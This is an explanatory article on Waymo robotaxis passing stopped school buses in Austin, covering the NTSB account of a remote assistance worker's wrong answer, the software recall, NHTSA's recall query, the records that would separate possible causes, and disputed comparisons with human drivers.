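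The Waymo's software sent a question to a remote assistance worker in Novi, Michigan, who could advise the car: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus, and the worker answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the car behind followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, five of them with human drivers, and none crashed.

The worker clearly misread the scene. The vehicle was a school bus with its signals active, so the right answer was "Yes". Driving on would have been reasonable if the worker's answer had been true. Remote assistance can therefore introduce a perception error even when the car's sensors are working well.

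The NTSB does not explain why the worker answered "No". The video may have been unclear or delayed. The question also had two parts, so "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. Four cars had driven past the bus before the worker replied, and someone who noticed them might have concluded that the bus was not loading. An incidental cue would then have misled a person rather than a classifier, but there is no evidence that this happened.

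It is also unclear what the car's software had detected. The car sent a query about a school bus with active signals, so the software must have registered that as a possibility. If its confidence was low, better recognition might have prevented the incident by making the query unnecessary. The system also had a design fault if confidence was already very high and the query was only a check, because one wrong answer could override a correct sensor reading.

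The November repair could not have prevented this incident if the software accepted the worker's answer. In the numerical example, a "No" might lower s from 95% to 5%. The new rule applies only when s is above 50%, so the car would treat the bus as an ordinary parked vehicle and drive round it.

Video from a camera on the bus would have looked almost the same in this case as in the ones that led to the recall, with a Waymo stopping and then driving on too soon. Anyone who saw only that video could easily have concluded that the software repair had failed to correct the priority.

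This NTSB account, published on 3 March 2026, is preliminary and gives no probable cause. The agency is also investigating the other incidents in Austin, including one involving a bus on a special-needs route two days after this incident. It has not said whether remote workers played a part in those incidents.

### The investigation into the repair

On 20 November 2025, the Austin school district wrote to Waymo that five of Waymo's 19 violations had occurred after the company's 5 November letter saying that software updates were in place (Austin ISD, 2025). In one of these, a Waymo passed a stopped school bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop operating during the hours when children travel to and from school, and Waymo declined.

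These five violations are weak evidence against the repair, because Waymo was still installing it until 17 November and some of the cars may have had the old software. Later incidents are stronger evidence. Blad describes one on 19 December in which a Waymo moved through an opposing lane as a child prepared to cross the street to a waiting bus.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall has worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency's reason: "a majority of incidents occurred after the ... remedy date". The filing, RQ26006, closes the earlier investigation and keeps the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). NHTSA has not yet found that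 the remedy failed, and will assess whether it was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026", according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

The repair may have helped, although NHTSA's statement suggests it did nothing. Most incidents could have occurred after the repair because that period may be longer. For example, if violations fell from 1.5 a week in the 13 weeks before the repair to 0.8 a week in the 26 weeks after it, there would be about 20 before and 21 after, even though the weekly rate had almost halved.

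In Austin the rate seems to have fallen further than that. The district counted 19 violations in about the first 13 weeks of the school year. Harris (2026), a critic of Waymo, put the total at 25 about four months later. That is roughly one new violation every three weeks, down from three every two weeks, though school holidays account for a little of the fall. Atlanta's total rose from six to nine between November and late January.

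By these public counts, most incidents happened before the repair was complete. NHTSA must therefore have counted a different set, perhaps including incidents in other cities or incidents Waymo reported from its own records. The incidents recorded by bus cameras in Austin may not be typical of the rest, which complicates the search for a cause.

Waymo's reply is also weak evidence that a later repair worked. A citation requires someone to notice the violation and report it. Austin's buses have cameras that do this automatically, but many districts' buses don't, so some violations may have gone uncited. Waymo's first known event, on 22 September 2025, did not lead to a citation, and the company found it by monitoring its fleet. Schools were also closed for a large part of the period since March.

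Neither agency had published a finding on the later incidents by mid-November 2026. At least one of those incidents, in January, involved a wrong answer from a remote worker. Others could have involved missed signals, a priority rule that the repair did not fully correct, or a cause that nobody outside Waymo has thought of.

### Records that would separate the causes

Outsiders mostly have videos from the buses, which show what the car did but not why. They would need Waymo's internal records to tell the causes apart.

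| Cause | What the records would show | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Software misses the bus or its signals | No school bus, or a school bus with inactive signals, among the detected objects | Better recognition |
| Wrong prediction | Bus and signals correct, but a prediction that the bus is about to leave | Better prediction, or a rule that puts the stop first |
| Wrong priority | Bus, signals and predictions all correct, but a plan to drive on | A rule that puts the stop first |
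| Wrong answer from a remote worker | A "No" shortly before the car moves, with the bus's signals active in the video | Clearer video, a simpler question or a second check |

More than one row can apply to the same incident. According to the recall report, the autumn incidents involved both a wrong prediction and a wrong priority.

In an information request dated 3 December 2025, NHTSA (2025) asked Waymo for most of these records. For each incident, it wanted:

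- the exact software version;
- video from at least 30 seconds before the possible violation until at least 30 seconds after it;
- the same period shown with the car's planned paths and the predicted movements of other road users;
- any further views of perception or planning needed to explain the decision;
- the time of any request for remote assistance, and all video of the worker's involvement.

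The agency also asked how Waymo's software detects and classifies stopped school buses, and what criteria the software or a remote worker uses to decide that the car can proceed.

The software version is especially useful for the November incidents because it would show which cars already had the repair. For the January incident, the most useful record would be the video as the worker in Michigan saw it, with the same quality and delay. A clean recording from the car would not show whether the worker's "No" was careless or a reasonable response to a bad picture.

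Engineers could also rerun an incident on the same software version, correcting one item at a time. If they changed the worker's "No" to "Yes" and the car stayed stopped, the wrong answer had caused it to drive on. If the car still drove on, the software had a further fault.

NHTSA's letter covers incidents only up to its date, so it does not include the one in January. Much of what Waymo supplied may also stay confidential. The NTSB usually publishes its evidence. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman argues that this is much of the investigation's value, because other companies can learn from details that Waymo would otherwise keep private. He expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

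### The comparison with human drivers

Waymo has answered criticism by comparing its cars with human drivers. In KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025), its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the cars have twelve times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) adds the company's figure of 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries. Outside evidence broadly supports the claim that Waymo's cars crash less. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* describes a study that found their crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles. In Austin their rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, but the sample was small.

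These figures cover all driving, and passing a stopped school bus rarely ends in a crash, so a car could do it every day and still have an excellent crash record. Koopman objects to the comparison for this reason. He argues that a robotaxi should be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver in each specific situation, and that a good average doesn't excuse a clear and avoidable failure. He thinks Waymo should have kept its cars away from loading buses until it could show that it had solved the problem.

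Peña has also claimed that Waymo's cars do better than human drivers around school buses. He mentioned "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" but did not give the share in which a car failed to stop. Waymo states in the recall report that its safety board reviewed rates for human drivers before deciding on the recall, but the report does not include those rates.

The critics' figures have a similar gap, because they count violations per vehicle and a robotaxi spends far more of the day on the road than a private car. Koopman divides 24 violations in Austin by a fleet of about 200 cars to get 12%, against roughly 1% for human drivers. Harris assumes just over 100 Waymos and gets one violation for every four cars, against one for every 263 ordinary vehicles, which is 65 times the human rate. If a robotaxi meets ten times as many stopped school buses as a private car, Koopman's ratio per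 encounter falls from 12 to 1.2 and Harris's from 65 to 6.5.

The critics also point out that few human drivers reoffend, whereas Waymo's cars kept passing buses. About 98% of the drivers Austin ticketed in the first semester did not get a second ticket, according to an assistant police chief whom Koopman quotes. But the critics are comparing individual people with a whole fleet. Waymo's cars run the same software, so one fault can appear in all of them, and ticketing one car changes nothing until Waymo repairs the software.

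A fair comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers needs the number of times each met a stopped school bus, as well as the number of times each passed one. In the December letter, NHTSA asked Waymo for its cars' encounters with stopped buses. Bus cameras could provide the figure for human drivers if someone counted the cars that stopped as well as those that didn't.
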